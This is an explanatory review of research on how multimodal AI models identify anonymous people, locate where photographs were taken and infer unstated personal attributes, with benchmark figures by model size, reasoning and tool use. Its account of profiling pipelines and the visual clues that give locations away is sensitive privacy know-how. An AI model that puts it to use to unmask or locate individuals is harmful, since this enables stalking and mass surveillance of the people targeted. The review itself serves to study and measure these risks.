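# How the ability to deanonymize people grows with scale in multimodal AI models

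## What deanonymization is and how its growth is measured

Deanonymization means finding the real identity of a person whose name is missing from a record, a photograph or an online account. The term also covers linking two accounts that belong to the same person, even if neither has a name. For decades researchers mostly studied how an outsider could restore names that an organization, such as a hospital or company, had removed from published datasets. The subject has widened since AI models became able to extract facts from the free text and pictures that people post. Older methods needed those facts in structured tables.

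Two other abilities contribute to deanonymization. Attribute inference means deducing facts that a person did not state, such as age, income, occupation or home city. For example, a reader can make a fair guess at the age and home city of someone who complains online about the price of a tram pass and their child's first week at school. Geolocation means using what a photograph shows to estimate where it was taken, without the coordinates that many phones store in the image file. A multimodal model, which takes in images and sometimes sound as well as text, can attempt both.

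### From a profile to a name

Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, describe deanonymization as profiling an anonymous person and then matching the profile to a known identity. (LLMs are large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots.) Matching involves searching for candidates and then verifying a match.

The owner of an anonymous account might write about work and occasionally post a picture. The system builds a profile by guessing a profession and rough age from the text and a district from the view through a window. The search then compares this profile with a candidate pool, which is the set of people or accounts that may contain the right one. The pool can be a fixed database or the open web. During verification, the system compares the few best candidates with the original material in detail, then either names one or abstains.

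An early mistake is hard to correct. If the profile has the wrong city, the right person may never reach the shortlist, and then even careful verification cannot find them. In one test by Lermen and colleagues, the search placed the right Reddit account among the top 15 of 10,000 about 80% of the time, so the later steps could succeed at most about 80% of the time. The early steps can also do harm on their own, because a stalker who already knows a victim's name needs only their location.

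### Why a few facts are enough

The bit, a unit from information theory, measures how far a fact narrows down who a person could be. Each bit halves the number of remaining candidates. A fact that is true of a share *p* of the population supplies −log₂(*p*) bits, the formula that the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, uses to explain the subject. The world has about 8.2 billion people, and log₂ of 8.2 billion is 32.9, so about 33 bits single out one person.

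Knowing that the person lives in a city of one million cuts the number of candidates by a factor of 8,200, which provides 13 bits and leaves about 20 still needed. If the residents' ages are spread evenly over 80 years, a full date of birth provides nearly 15 more bits and leaves about 34 people. Knowing the person's sex halves that to about 17. An occupation held by one resident in 200 provides 7.6 bits, and only about four are still needed, so most likely only one person fits. People mention most of these facts in passing.

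Bits can be added only if the facts are independent. By EFF's figures, a star sign provides 3.58 bits alone, 1.63 bits to someone who knows that the person was born in December, and none to someone who knows the birthday. Occupation and city can overlap in the same way, since a deckhand is more likely than most people to live in a fishing port. Rarer facts also provide more bits. Using 2007 populations, EFF put the ZIP code 90210 in Beverly Hills, with 21,733 residents, at 18.2 bits, and a Louisville ZIP code with 452 residents at 23.8. A person with an unusual job in a small town is therefore much less anonymous than the average suggests. A model that is only fairly sure of someone's city gains fewer than the 13 bits that knowing the city would provide, and if its guess is wrong, it has ruled out the person it was looking for.

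### The classic results

The best-known demonstration is from 2000. *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely* (Sweeney, 2000) used summary data from the 1990 US census to estimate that 87% of Americans (216 million of 248 million) had a combination of five-digit ZIP code, sex and date of birth that nobody else shared. The share fell to 53% when town replaced ZIP code, and to 18% when county did. Sweeney calls such a combination a quasi-identifier, meaning a set of details that don't name anyone but together narrow the possibilities to one person or a few.

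To put a name to a unique record, someone has to find the same facts listed with a name. Sweeney bought the voter list of Cambridge, Massachusetts, for twenty dollars. It included the names and addresses of 54,805 voters, along with each voter's ZIP code, birth date and sex. These three fields also appeared in hospital data that many states collected and shared without names.

Golle, in *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population*, repeated the exercise on the 2000 census and got 63% rather than 87%. The figure is sensitive because the three facts together carry only slightly more information than is needed to pick out one American. Cook, in *Bits of information in age, birthday, and birthdate*, puts them at 29.7 bits, while picking out one American takes between 28 and 29, so some people will share all three facts with a neighbour.

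People's tastes can identify them as well as their demographics can. In 2006 Netflix published the film ratings of 480,189 subscribers, without their names, for a contest to improve its recommendations. In *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets*, Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008) asked how much an outsider would have to know about a subscriber to find that person's record. Singling out one subscriber among 480,189 takes about 19 bits of information. Eight ratings and their dates were enough for 99% of records, even if two of the ratings were wrong and the dates were off by up to two weeks. Two ratings were enough for 68% of records if the dates were accurate to within three days. The method scored every record by how well it fit the known ratings, giving more weight to rarely watched films, and declared a match only if the best record scored well above the second best. Narayanan and Shmatikov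 then used public reviews on the Internet Movie Database to find the Netflix records of known users, which revealed their apparent political preferences.

Movement data can also single people out. In 2013 Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and colleagues reported that four points, each a place and a time, were enough to single out 95% of the people in a mobile-phone dataset of 1.5 million. Critics replied that this was an effect of small datasets, and one estimated that only about 1% of people would be unique among roughly 20 million. Farzanehfar, Houssiau and de Montjoye tested this objection in *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets* (2021), using three months of phone records from a million people. With three known points, the share of unique people fell only from 98% to 93% as the sample grew from 100,000 people to the full million. Their statistical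 model estimates that four points would single out 93% of people in a population of 60 million. Without the model, they could prove only that the share is at least 22%, which is still far above that critic's estimate.

All these attacks used structured data: census fields, star ratings, and phone-mast locations by hour. Forum posts and holiday pictures are unstructured. Lermen and colleagues say this is why pseudonymous accounts remained largely safe from deanonymization, because an attacker needed either data that an algorithm could match or many hours of a skilled investigator's time.

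### Practical obscurity

Lawyers use the term "practical obscurity" for the protection people have because finding and combining public facts about them takes a lot of work. The phrase comes from a 1989 US Supreme Court decision, in a case where news reporters had asked for the FBI's "rap sheets" on several people. A rap sheet lists a person's arrests, charges and convictions. Each entry had been public at some point in a local court. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Privacy Protection Under the Supreme Court's Reporters Committee Decision* (1989), the Court still found a strong privacy interest in the compiled record, because it gathered "otherwise hard-to-obtain information".

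AI directly affects that cost. An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as web search. Lermen and colleagues paid between $1 and $4 to run their agent on each profile, and *Profiling for Pennies* (2026) puts the cost of profiling one person at less than $3. Both figures are for running a system that researchers had already built. In *AI Agents Enable Mass Profiling*, Paleka, Lermen and colleagues (2026) say that cost is what has always protected privacy online, because the average person was never worth investigating. They report that their agents match professional investigators at one eighteenth of the price. In *Agentic AI-Powered Re-Identification*, Thees, Müller and Templ (2026) see a similar threat to the location records that commercial data brokers collect.

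On this view, a model does not have to be better than a good detective to affect people's anonymity. Lermen and colleagues say that a skilled investigator would also recognise the clues in their results, and that the difference is the cost. Any account of how the ability grows therefore has to track both how often a system is right and how much it costs to run on one more person.

### Four meanings of "scale"

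In AI research, "scale" usually refers to a model's number of parameters (the values adjusted during training), the amount of its training data and the computation used to train it. A larger model trained on more text and pictures can retain more details that help identify a place or a person, such as the road markings of one country or the slang of one trade. This effect is hard to isolate because developers seldom disclose the scale of their best models. Researchers often compare successive releases instead, but these differ in many ways besides size.

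One such difference is post-training for reasoning, in which developers train a model further, often by rewarding correct answers, so that it works through a problem at length before replying. Two models of equal size can differ greatly in this respect. In geolocation, this training can lead a model to check its general impression of a street against the script on a shop sign instead of relying on the impression alone.

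Test-time compute is the computation a model uses while answering, for example on longer reasoning or more searches. Users can often increase it, or give the model more access to tools, without changing the model itself. In the tests in *Profiling for Pennies*, web search made profiling feasible, while allowing models to reason raised coverage slightly. Without web access, the model DeepSeek V3 found an average of only 2.9 web addresses and facts, so the material came mostly from outside the model rather than from its memory. Longer reasoning helps more at the verification stage, when the evidence has already been gathered. Even there, when Lermen and colleagues matched LinkedIn profiles to accounts on the forum Hacker News, it helped only at the strictest standard of certainty.

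"At scale" can also refer to the number of people targeted, which can grow without any change to the model if the price of an attack falls. Having more targets can also make an attack more accurate. One technique from Lermen and colleagues ranks proposed matches by comparing them with one another. This works well with thousands of targets but is useless with only one.

A larger candidate pool makes each identification harder, unlike a longer list of targets. In *A scaling law to model the effectiveness of identification techniques*, Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye (2025) give the example of a method that correctly identifies 99% of people in a pool of 100 and 80% in a pool of 1,000. Their formula predicts that it would identify about 21% in a pool of 10,000. Success falls far more slowly in the phone records studied by Farzanehfar and colleagues, because four points in space and time contain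 more information than is needed to single a person out. A success rate is therefore hard to interpret without the size of the pool.

### The measures

The basic measure for geolocation is distance error, the number of kilometres between the guessed place and the true one. Researchers usually report the median, because one guess on the wrong continent can greatly inflate the mean. If five guesses miss by 0.4, 8, 30, 300 and 6,000 kilometres, the median error is 30 kilometres and the mean is nearly 1,270. Another measure, accuracy within a radius, is the share of guesses that fall within a chosen distance of the true place. In this example it is 40% for 25 kilometres, roughly the extent of a city, and 20% for one kilometre. A model can improve at one radius but not at another, and it makes a large difference to the person in the picture whether the model finds the right country or the right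 street.

For identification there are two questions, how many of the system's answers are right and how many people it finds. Precision is the share of the identifications made that are correct. Recall is the share of identifiable people whom the system correctly identifies. The two pull against each other, because a system that reports its confidence can answer only when it is sure, or answer more freely and be wrong more often. Suppose a test has 100 anonymous accounts, and 80 of their owners are in the candidate pool:

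| Confidence required | Accounts named | Correct | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 20 | 20 | 100% | 25% |
| Medium | 40 | 36 | 90% | 45% |
| Low | 80 | 56 | 70% | 70% |

Recall at 90% precision is the recall a system reaches when it abstains often enough for 90% of its guesses to be right. In the table it is 45%. Fixing the precision makes systems comparable, since otherwise one could look better by guessing more. A high precision requirement also suits the threat of deanonymization at scale. Someone pursuing one person can tolerate errors and check a shortlist by hand, but someone running a system on 100,000 accounts cannot check every match, and each false match attributes words to a person who didn't write them.

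These figures depend on how researchers build the test. In most of their experiments, Lermen and colleagues included every person sought in the pool, which is the best case for an attacker. If most are absent, many more of the guesses will be false. Researchers also need to know the right answers, so they often choose people who openly linked their accounts, and remove those links before the test. Such people were probably never careful about anonymity. Lermen and colleagues accept that this method may overstate recall for ordinary users, but argue that the rate of false matches should be similar, because a well-calibrated attacker has no reason to guess wrongly more often when the target is more careful.

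## Finding where a photograph was taken

Geolocation is easier to score than identifying people because phones and street-mapping cars can record the coordinates of every picture they take. The first systems searched for a similar photograph with a known location, and later ones sorted pictures into cells on a map. Today anyone can show a picture to a general vision-language model and ask where it was taken.

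### Stored photographs and map cells

James Hays and Alexei Efros built the best-known early system, Im2GPS, in 2008. It had a library of more than six million photographs with GPS coordinates. Given a new picture, it described the colours, textures and overall layout as a list of numbers, found the library pictures with the most similar numbers, and estimated the location from their coordinates. Liu, Deng and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mission: Impossible* that a system of this kind learns nothing general about places. It does badly where the scene has changed since the library pictures were taken, or where the library has few or no pictures, as may be the case for a farm track.

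In 2016 Tobias Weyand, Ilya Kostrikov and James Philbin turned the task into classification with a system called PlaNet. They divided the Earth's surface into about 26,000 cells, with smaller cells where people take more photographs, and trained a neural network on millions of pictures to estimate the probability that a new one came from each cell. Such a network can learn that red soil and a certain kind of road marking often occur together in one country, which helps it place a photograph of a road that was not in its training pictures. The size of the cells limits the system's accuracy. If a cell is 200 km across, the system can pick the right one and still be 100 km off, but if the cells are tiny, most contain too few photographs to learn from.

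PIGEON, which Lukas Haas and colleagues published in 2024, combined the two methods. Its cells followed administrative boundaries, and its training penalised a wrong cell less if it was close to the right one. After choosing a cell, the system refined its guess by comparing the picture with groups of training photographs from that cell. Haas and colleagues trained it on scenes from GeoGuessr, an online game in which players guess where a street scene is on a map, and reported that over 40% of its guesses fell within 25 km of the true location. They did not release the trained model. In *Evaluating Precise Geolocation Inference Capabilities of Vision Language Models*, Jay, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) attribute this to the ethical risks of public use.

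Matching is still useful for indoor photographs, which seldom show a street sign or a skyline. A system can place a picture of a hotel room if its library has another picture of the same room. Commercial tools such as Raven use this method. Their accuracy depends mostly on what the library contains, so until outsiders repeat the test, a vendor's figure is a claim about only its own library and test pictures. Other vendors offer outdoor geolocation. Liu and colleagues say that one such product, GeoSpy, gives a detailed justification with each location.

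### Reasoning from visible clues

A general vision-language model can geolocate photographs without being trained specifically for it. It has learned from a very large collection of text and pictures, some of which describe or show places, and can combine that knowledge with what it reads in a photograph. In an example from *From Pixels to Places* (2025), Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro narrowed down the location of a street scene in Jakarta. It read a bus-crossing warning sign in Indonesian that named Transjakarta, a bus network that runs only in that city. A number plate beginning with B fit the same area. The model then named an apartment block in the background and used its position to propose a street and the camera's direction. The reference answer gives only the city, so it cannot confirm the street.

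A model's written explanation may not reflect how it reached its answer, as Jay and colleagues warn. Experiments that remove a clue are better evidence. In *Doxing via the Lens*, Luo, Lu and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI's o3, a model trained to reason at length before answering, a photograph of a lakeside church in Suzhou, China, and it named the church. When they covered the church's steel cross, o3 could name only the city, apparently from the water and the skyline. In other pictures, several clues pointed to the same place, and covering one made little difference. On a small set of photographs, o3 placed 47% within 564 metres of the true location, but only 7% after the researchers blurred the relevant clues by hand.

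Luo and colleagues sorted the clues in three models' outputs into 102 kinds. The most common included architectural style, vegetation, text on street signs, number plate designs, and town-issued household waste bins. Few people would think to check a photograph for these before posting it.

### How accurate the models are

Jay and colleagues tested models on 1,602 Google Street View images from random points near 1,563 cities in 88 countries. The camera faced in a random direction, so the models had probably not been trained on the same views. Each model was given one image at a time. OpenAI's o1 did best, with a median error of 183 km. It named the right country for 85% of images and the right city for 14%. GPT-4o, which lacks o1's training in reasoning, had a median error of 216 km. The mean errors were several times larger, at 681 km for o1 and 877 km for GPT-4o.

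An error of 183 km narrows a search to a region and leaves the address unknown. People's own pictures often contain much more information than a random stretch of road. Grainge, Waheed and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Geolocation Capabilities, Limitations and Societal Risks of Generative Vision-Language Models*, tested 25 models on four collections. GPT-4.1 did best on all four by their distance measures:

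| Collection | What it contains | GPT-4.1's result |
|---|---|---|
| GPTGeoChat | Images resembling social-media posts | 61% within 1 km |
| Im2GPS | 237 varied outdoor pictures from the photo site Flickr | 23% within 1 km |
| Im2GPS3k | 3,000 pictures of the same kind | 19% within 1 km |
| OSV5 | 500 street views from around the world, some of them rural | 12% within 100 km |

The last result is worse than it looks next to the others, because its radius is a hundred times larger. About 85% of the GPTGeoChat images contain text, so in many of them the name of a shop or restaurant may have been enough to find the location. The 61% figure therefore applies better to photos that show a business's name than to all the photos people post.

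Luo and colleagues studied more private pictures. They took 500 photographs with iPhones in six parts of California, including staged selfies, homes, and scenes visible only as reflections in cars or windows. They counted an answer as precise if it fell within 564 metres (1,850 feet) of the true location, the radius that California's privacy law uses to define precise geolocation. For comparison, they recruited 268 people through an online work platform who could search the web but had less than six months' experience of working out where photographs were taken.

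| | Share of photographs answered | Placed within 564 metres | Median error of the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-expert people | 99% | 6.0% | 37 km |
| OpenAI o3 | 81% | 14.7% | 5.5 km |
| GPT-5 | 78% | 17.4% | 4.4 km |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85% | 19.7% | 4.6 km |

The middle column is the fairest comparison, because it counts an unanswered photograph as a failure. The medians leave out the pictures that a model declined, which may have been the hardest. By that measure, o3 was more than twice as likely as a non-expert to find the precise place. Averaged over the models, the precise share was 11 percentage points lower for pictures of homes than for pictures of a person in public, and about three points lower again for pictures that showed both a person and a home. It was lowest for reflections, at 3.5%. All these photographs came from one heavily photographed American state, so the figures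 may be much too high for other places.

### Larger models and newer models

The most direct evidence about size comes from families of same-generation models from one developer. Grainge and colleagues tested three such families. The table gives the share of pictures that each model placed within 1 km of the true location, from smallest model to largest.

| Family | Images resembling social-media posts | Flickr pictures (Im2GPS3k) |
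|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano, mini, full | 30%, 52%, 61% | 4.7%, 12.1%, 19.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B, Flash, Pro | 22%, 36%, 50% | 6.6%, 10.9%, 14.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, 32B, 72B | 9%, 31%, 36% | 4.3%, 7.1%, 6.9% |

Accuracy rises with model size at almost every step. Alibaba's Qwen is the only one of these families whose sizes are all public (7, 32 and 72 billion parameters), and most of its gain came between the 7 and 32 billion parameter models. Even within a family, models may differ in more than size, since a developer may train its small models differently.

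On plain streets, how much size helps depends on the model family. Jay and colleagues found almost equal median errors for the same three Gemini models, at 305, 299 and 287 km. But GPT-4o had a median error of 216 km, compared with 381 km for the smaller GPT-4o mini. On the worldwide street views that Grainge and colleagues used, GPT-4.1 nano, GPT-4.1 mini and the full GPT-4.1 placed 0.2%, 4.6% and 11.6% of the images within 100 km of the correct location.

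In South Korea, model size made more difference to finding a photograph's neighbourhood than its region. Wang, Shao and Kim (2025), in *AI Knows Where You Are*, built a test called KoreaGEO from 1,080 Korean street scenes. GPT-4o placed 7.6% of them within 1 km of their true location, and the smaller GPT-4o mini placed 3.8%. Within 100 km, the figures were 65% and 62%, but South Korea is small enough that a model can come that close without recognising much.

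Some comparisons between larger and smaller models are unusable. Jay and colleagues report the same median error to two decimal places, and the same accuracy for cities and countries, for Anthropic's large Claude 3 Opus and small Claude 3 Haiku, which suggests a copying mistake. In tests by Grainge and colleagues, Meta's larger Llama 3.2 model placed 15% of the Im2GPS pictures within 1 km of their true location, but none of the social-media-like images. Such a gap is more likely to come from answers in the wrong format than from a lack of knowledge.

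Newer models do not always do better. On the social-media-like images, GPT-4 Turbo scored 60%, GPT-4o 57% and GPT-4.1 61%. On the worldwide street views, though, the share of guesses within 100 km of the true location rose from 4.0% to 6.2% and then 11.6% across the same three models. Progress may have been easier to see on the street views because the earlier models had already solved most of the easy social-media-like images.

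Refusals distort many of these rankings. The reasoning model o3 placed only 37% of the social-media-like images within 1 km, well behind GPT-4.1. But it named the right city more often than any other model, averaging 41% across the four collections. It refused or failed to give usable coordinates in a third of cases, and the smaller o4-mini did so in 61%.

The same problem affects the largest test of 2026 models. In *GeoGuesser Bench*, Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026) let 23 models explore street scenes by turning the camera, zooming and moving along the road, for up to 40 steps. The models then gave coordinates for the starting point. Each answer earned up to 5,000 points, and the score halved with every 1,034 km of error. On 80 places the researchers chose themselves, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 4,550 points. Its median score of 4,984 corresponds to an error of about 5 km. That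 is far less than the 183 km that o1 managed on single images, but the difference doesn't measure two years' progress, because the places were different and the newer model could look around.

Within this test, some newer releases seem to have made enormous leaps:

| Model | Average score, failures counted as zero | Places without a valid answer, of 80 | Average score where it answered |
|---|---|---|---|
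| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3,364 | 22 | 4,639 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4,501 | 4 | 4,738 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1,243 | 57 | 4,324 |
| GPT-5.4 | 4,221 | 0 | 4,221 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 2,956 | 6 | 3,196 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 3,996 | 1 | 4,047 |

GPT-5.2 declined to guess at 57 places, although a guess could not have lowered its score. GPT-5.4 answered for every place, which accounts for most of its lead. Claude Opus 4.6 usually failed because it used up its 40 steps. The two Qwen models are the fairest to compare, because both nearly always answered. The newer one's score corresponds to an error of 316 km, and the older one's to 668 km. Whether the improvement came from size, training data or training method cannot be determined from this test.

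Mao and colleagues also tested three sizes of Qwen3.5 on the same 80 places. Counting only valid answers, the models with 35, 122 and 397 billion parameters averaged 2,085, 3,588 and 3,588 points. However, the two smaller models gave valid answers for only 14 and 18 places, which might have been easy ones.

Less expensive models can also locate photographs. *Skill-Conditioned Visual Geolocation for Vision-Language Models* (2026) compares several systems on Im2GPS3k. GPT-5.2 placed 38% of the pictures within 25 km, and Qwen-3-VL-30B, a 30-billion-parameter model that anyone can download, placed 36%. Gemini 3.0 Flash placed 21% within 25 km but only 29% within 2,000 km, which suggests that it often gave no usable answer.

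### Longer reasoning

A model can spend more computation on a picture by reasoning for longer. *Where on Earth?* (Qian, Chen and colleagues, 2025) varied the amount of reasoning on a test called EarthWhere. In its first part, models saw 500 panoramas and chose between four countries for each, usually neighbours. The researchers had removed pictures with obvious giveaways such as flags, and those left offered few details to reason about. Raising the reasoning setting from medium to high improved o3's accuracy by 1.3% but lowered GPT-5's by 1.5% with web search and 2.5% without it.

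The second part had 310 more detailed pictures, taken from videos in which people work out a location step by step. For some questions, the model had to give an address and earned credit for each level it got right, from the country down to the street. On these questions, moving from low to medium reasoning raised the average score of three OpenAI models from 21.4% to 24.4% on pictures from the Chinese video site Bilibili, and from 74.2% to 78.6% on pictures from YouTube. Moving from medium to high reasoning didn't raise the average further. On the YouTube pictures, o3 improved from 80% to 90% while GPT-5 fell from 83% to 76%, but only about 26 of these questions came from YouTube, so two or three answers could account for much of either change.

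Qian and colleagues also describe how longer reasoning can fail. For one picture, the model GLM-4.5V correctly identified the territory and the shape of the coastline, but abandoned the right answer as it continued reasoning.

While these experiments compare more reasoning with less, Luo and colleagues came closer to comparing reasoning with none. They asked ordinary chat models to go through the visible clues before answering. On photographs that GPT-4.1 had already answered, the share it placed within 564 metres of the true location rose from 17% to 21%. Four models gained about five percentage points on average. The instruction gave no information about the place, so the gain must have come from using the picture and the model's existing knowledge better.

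Liu and colleagues report higher scores for Ethan, a system that also guides a model through step-by-step reasoning. It placed 29% of test pictures within 1 km and 91% within 200 km. But the team had set aside 30,000 pictures from the same collection for training, so the scores are not due to reasoning alone.

### Search and other tools

Web search can help a model locate a photograph, for example by finding the address of a shop whose name is only half readable. In the clearest test, Luo and colleagues gave o3 50 American street scenes with people in them. The model placed 16% within 564 metres without tools and 34% with web search, and its median error fell from 6.4 km to 1.1 km. It answered every question in both conditions, so refusals cannot explain the difference. However, the set is small, and the gain amounts to nine more pictures.

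A second test by the same researchers probably overstates the benefit of tools. They took photographs for which o3 had either missed by more than 30 km or given no usable answer, and retried them with the version of o3 that had tools. The average error fell from 169 km to 43 km. But some failures are bad luck, so retrying only failures would lower the average error even without tools. A fair test would also have repeated the photographs that o3 got right.

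In EarthWhere, the value of search depended on the picture. Search lowered accuracy slightly on the country questions, by 1.7% on average, and GPT-4o lost 13.2%. In one case GPT-4o had used the trees and fencing to reach the right answer, but overlooked them when it could search. On the more detailed pictures from YouTube, search helped most models:

| Model | Within 1 km without search | Within 1 km with search |
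|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 58% | 66% |
| GPT-5 | 51% | 64% |
| o4-mini | 27% | 53% |
| o3 | 55% | 55% |

These pictures come from public videos that reveal the location, so a search could have found the answer directly. That would make search look more useful than it is for a picture that nobody has discussed online.

Reverse image search, which looks for similar pictures on the web, has produced mixed results. When Jay and colleagues gave GPT-4o the top ten results from Google Lens, its median error rose from 197 km to 368 km, seemingly because irrelevant matches misled it. The recorded share of photos placed in the right country also fell from 80% to 4%. That is hard to reconcile with a median error of 368 km, so a scoring fault may account for part of the drop.

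*GEO-Detective* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent built around o3 that judges how hard a picture is to locate and then chooses tools, including reverse image search and cropping. The agent was compared with o3 alone on 1,000 Flickr pictures. On the 349 pictures rated difficult, the agent named the right country for 40.1%, compared with 35.5% for o3 alone, and the right city for 11.7%, compared with 9.7%. On moderately difficult pictures, the agent did slightly worse than o3 alone.

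Much of the agent's advantage came from answering more often. On the difficult pictures, o3 alone answered "unknown" 46% of the time, compared with 23% for the agent. When they gave an answer, o3 alone was right about the country roughly two thirds of the time and the agent about half. The agent therefore had higher recall but lower precision.

The tests by Mao and colleagues show that models can also waste effort on tools. Web search raised the scores of only 4 of 13 models on the researchers' own set of locations. It nearly doubled the score of the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 on rounds from the GeoGuessr world championship, mainly because the model stopped declining to answer. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored zero on all 42 of those rounds after using up its steps searching.

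Extra views of the same place can help a larger model more than a smaller one. When Jay and colleagues let models turn the camera and guess five times, GPT-4o's median error fell from 226 km to 140 km, but GPT-4o mini's fell only from 444 km to 434 km. A model could realistically have such views if a person has posted several pictures from one spot, but not if there is only one photograph.

A picture's caption can matter more than any of these tools. In KoreaGEO, Gemini 2.5 Pro placed 16% of pictures within 1 km using the image alone, and 56% when a caption gave away much of the answer by mentioning the place or somewhere nearby. Captions about everyday activities had little effect. With them, o3 improved from 10% to 14%, while GPT-4o fell from 8% to 6%.

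### Where the ability breaks down

Some pictures, such as those of a blank wall, a patch of grass or an ordinary hotel room, do not contain enough information for anyone to place them. Zhang and colleagues scored how easy pictures were to place by adding points for landmarks, readable text and distinctive buildings, and subtracting points for rural or indoor scenes. o3 named the right city for 58% of the easiest pictures and 8% of those rated very difficult.

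Even a good model can often identify only the country or region where a photograph was taken. Mao and colleagues asked models to name the country, state, city or street of a scene. The five best models were right about the country in 82% to 89% of cases, but about the street in only 27% to 45%. The street figures are rough because there were only 11 street questions.

Hiding part of a scene gives less protection against the strongest models. When Mao and colleagues removed the top or bottom half of every view, Claude Opus 4.8 kept 98% of its score, GPT-5.5 kept 52%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro kept 33%. Some of the losses occurred because models ran out of steps while tilting the camera to see the missing half, which is impossible with a cropped photograph.

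Models are also weaker at locating photographs from regions that are rarely photographed, and the usual tests tend to miss this. Google Street View has little or no coverage of China, Russia and much of Africa, so a test that uses its images leaves out many of the places where models have probably learned least. *AI Sees Your Location, But With A Bias Toward The Wealthy World* (2025) used ten Street View images per city and reports a bias toward wealthier parts of the world.

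In EarthWhere, Gemini 2.5 Pro without search placed 58% of the pictures from YouTube within 1 km, but only 2% of those from Bilibili. The YouTube pictures are mostly from Europe and America, and the Bilibili pictures are mostly from China. Qian and colleagues attribute the gap to regional bias in the models. However, the two sites have different video makers, who may choose puzzles of different difficulty, and the Bilibili figure is based on 47 pictures. A fair comparison would need pictures with similar clues from both regions.

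All of KoreaGEO's pictures come from one country and one source, which avoids the difference between sites. Models often assigned scenes from other large cities, and from the towns around the capital, to Seoul. This is a sensible guess for a model that has seen far more of Seoul than of anywhere else in the country, but it gives residents of other cities some accidental protection. Even HyperCLOVA X, from the Korean company Naver, placed only 3.8% of scenes within 1 km of their true location, half GPT-4o's share.

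Finally, a high score may partly reflect memorisation of the test. The Im2GPS pictures have been public for years, and a model may have been trained on some of them together with their captions or coordinates. Recognising a street from other pictures of it is different, because that ability would also work on a stranger's new photograph. Jay and colleagues reduced the risk of memorisation by choosing random points and camera angles. Mao and colleagues checked for it by comparing scores on the championship rounds, which had been broadcast, with scores on places they had picked themselves. The models ranked almost identically on both, and 19 of 23 scored higher on the new places, so the broadcasts do not seem to have helped.

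Zhang and colleagues argue that memorized pictures cannot explain their agent's lead, because both systems used the same o3 model and would have benefited equally. But answers could still have leaked through the agent's image search, which could have found the test pictures' original Flickr posts and captions. To avoid pictures that might have been in the models' training data, Zhang and colleagues also tested the agent on Luo and colleagues' California photographs, which date from April 2025. The agent again did better on difficult pictures, but it sometimes did slightly worse on easier ones, for example when British-style decorations on a rural American house suggested Europe.

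## Inferring personal attributes from posts and images

Posts and pictures can reveal personal attributes that people never state, as well as where a photo was taken. Models score very high at inferring these attributes, but in some cases always guessing the most common answer would score almost as high.

### From a clue to an attribute

Suppose someone writes on a forum: "Marked the mocks tonight and half my Year 11s hadn't opened the book. I sat the last ever O-levels and we wouldn't have dared." "Mocks" and "Year 11" together suggest a school in England or Wales, and whoever marks the practice exams is almost certainly a teacher. Pupils there last sat O-levels in 1987, usually at 16, so the author was born around 1971. Teachers normally have a degree and are paid on a published scale, so the occupation also indicates the author's education and likely income range. The post doesn't indicate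 the author's sex, but a model that guesses "female" will usually be right because most secondary-school teachers in England are women.

Models can infer personal attributes from images in the same way. For example, someone might post a photo of a home-made loaf to ask for baking advice. A calendar on the wall behind it has blocks of four days marked "nights", and two small school bags with cartoon characters lie on a chair. A model can infer that someone in the home works shifts and that young children live there, which makes it likely that the baker is between 25 and 45. It cannot infer whether the baker is the one who works nights.

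People are poor at noticing such clues in advance. In *Beyond PII* (Wang and Feamster, 2026), 240 Americans judged what a model could infer from short texts and did only a little better than chance.

### Reddit comments

Much of the later work builds on a test by Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Memorization*. They sampled 520 public Reddit profiles with 5,814 comments, all from forums where people tend to mention personal details. The researchers read the profiles, labeled whichever of eight attributes they could infer, and rated how certain they were of each label. They could see which forum each comment came from and search the web for hard cases, while the models saw only the comments. The main test used the 1,066 labels that the researchers rated at least "quite certain".

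OpenAI's GPT-4 did best of nine models. Its first guess matched 85.5% of the labels, and one of its top three guesses matched 95.2%. The labels record what human readers concluded, and nobody checked them with the Reddit users. A model therefore cannot outscore people on this test, even if it notices something they missed. Two labellers independently covered about a quarter of the dataset and agreed on 222 of 246 labels (90%), so GPT-4's first guess matched the labels almost as often as the labellers matched each other.

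The labels also cover only about a quarter of the 4,160 possible profile-attribute pairs. For the rest, the researchers either found too little evidence or were too unsure. The 85.5% score therefore covers only facts that a careful reader could infer, and is weak evidence of how much a model could learn about a randomly chosen user.

Labelling took two people a total of 112 hours, which would cost about $2,250 at $20 an hour. GPT-4 took 27.5 minutes and cost about $20, making it roughly 240 times faster and 100 times cheaper. It was this fast partly because eight requests ran at once. For a single profile, GPT-4 took 5 to 20 seconds and a person usually took a few minutes.

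### Pictures without people

Some of the same researchers then ran a similar test on images. *Private Attribute Inference from Images with Vision-Language Models* (Tömekçe, Vero and colleagues, 2024) used Reddit pictures that mostly show rooms and objects, not people. The researchers labelled each picture using only the image and web search, then read the poster's last 100 comments and dropped any label that the comments contradicted, which left 554 labels. GPT-4V, the version of GPT-4 that accepts images, got 77.6% right overall and 76.4% when no part of a person was visible. The best of five openly available models, CogAgent-VQA, got 66.4%.

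The table gives the accuracy for each attribute, with the number of labels in brackets.

| Attribute | GPT-4 on Reddit comments | GPT-4V on Reddit pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 98% (279) | 95% (128) |
| Place of birth | 93% (41) | not tested |
| Relationship status | 92% (165) | 69% (26) |
| Home location | 86% (232) | 87% (77) |
| Age | 78% (120) | 74% (82) |
| Occupation | 72% (74) | 77% (31) |
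| Education | 68% (115) | 78% (36) |
| Income | 63% (40) | 46% (82) |

The picture test was more lenient about location, because naming the right country counted as correct even if the label gave a city. When GPT-4V had to match the city or state, its accuracy on home location fell from 87% to 58%.

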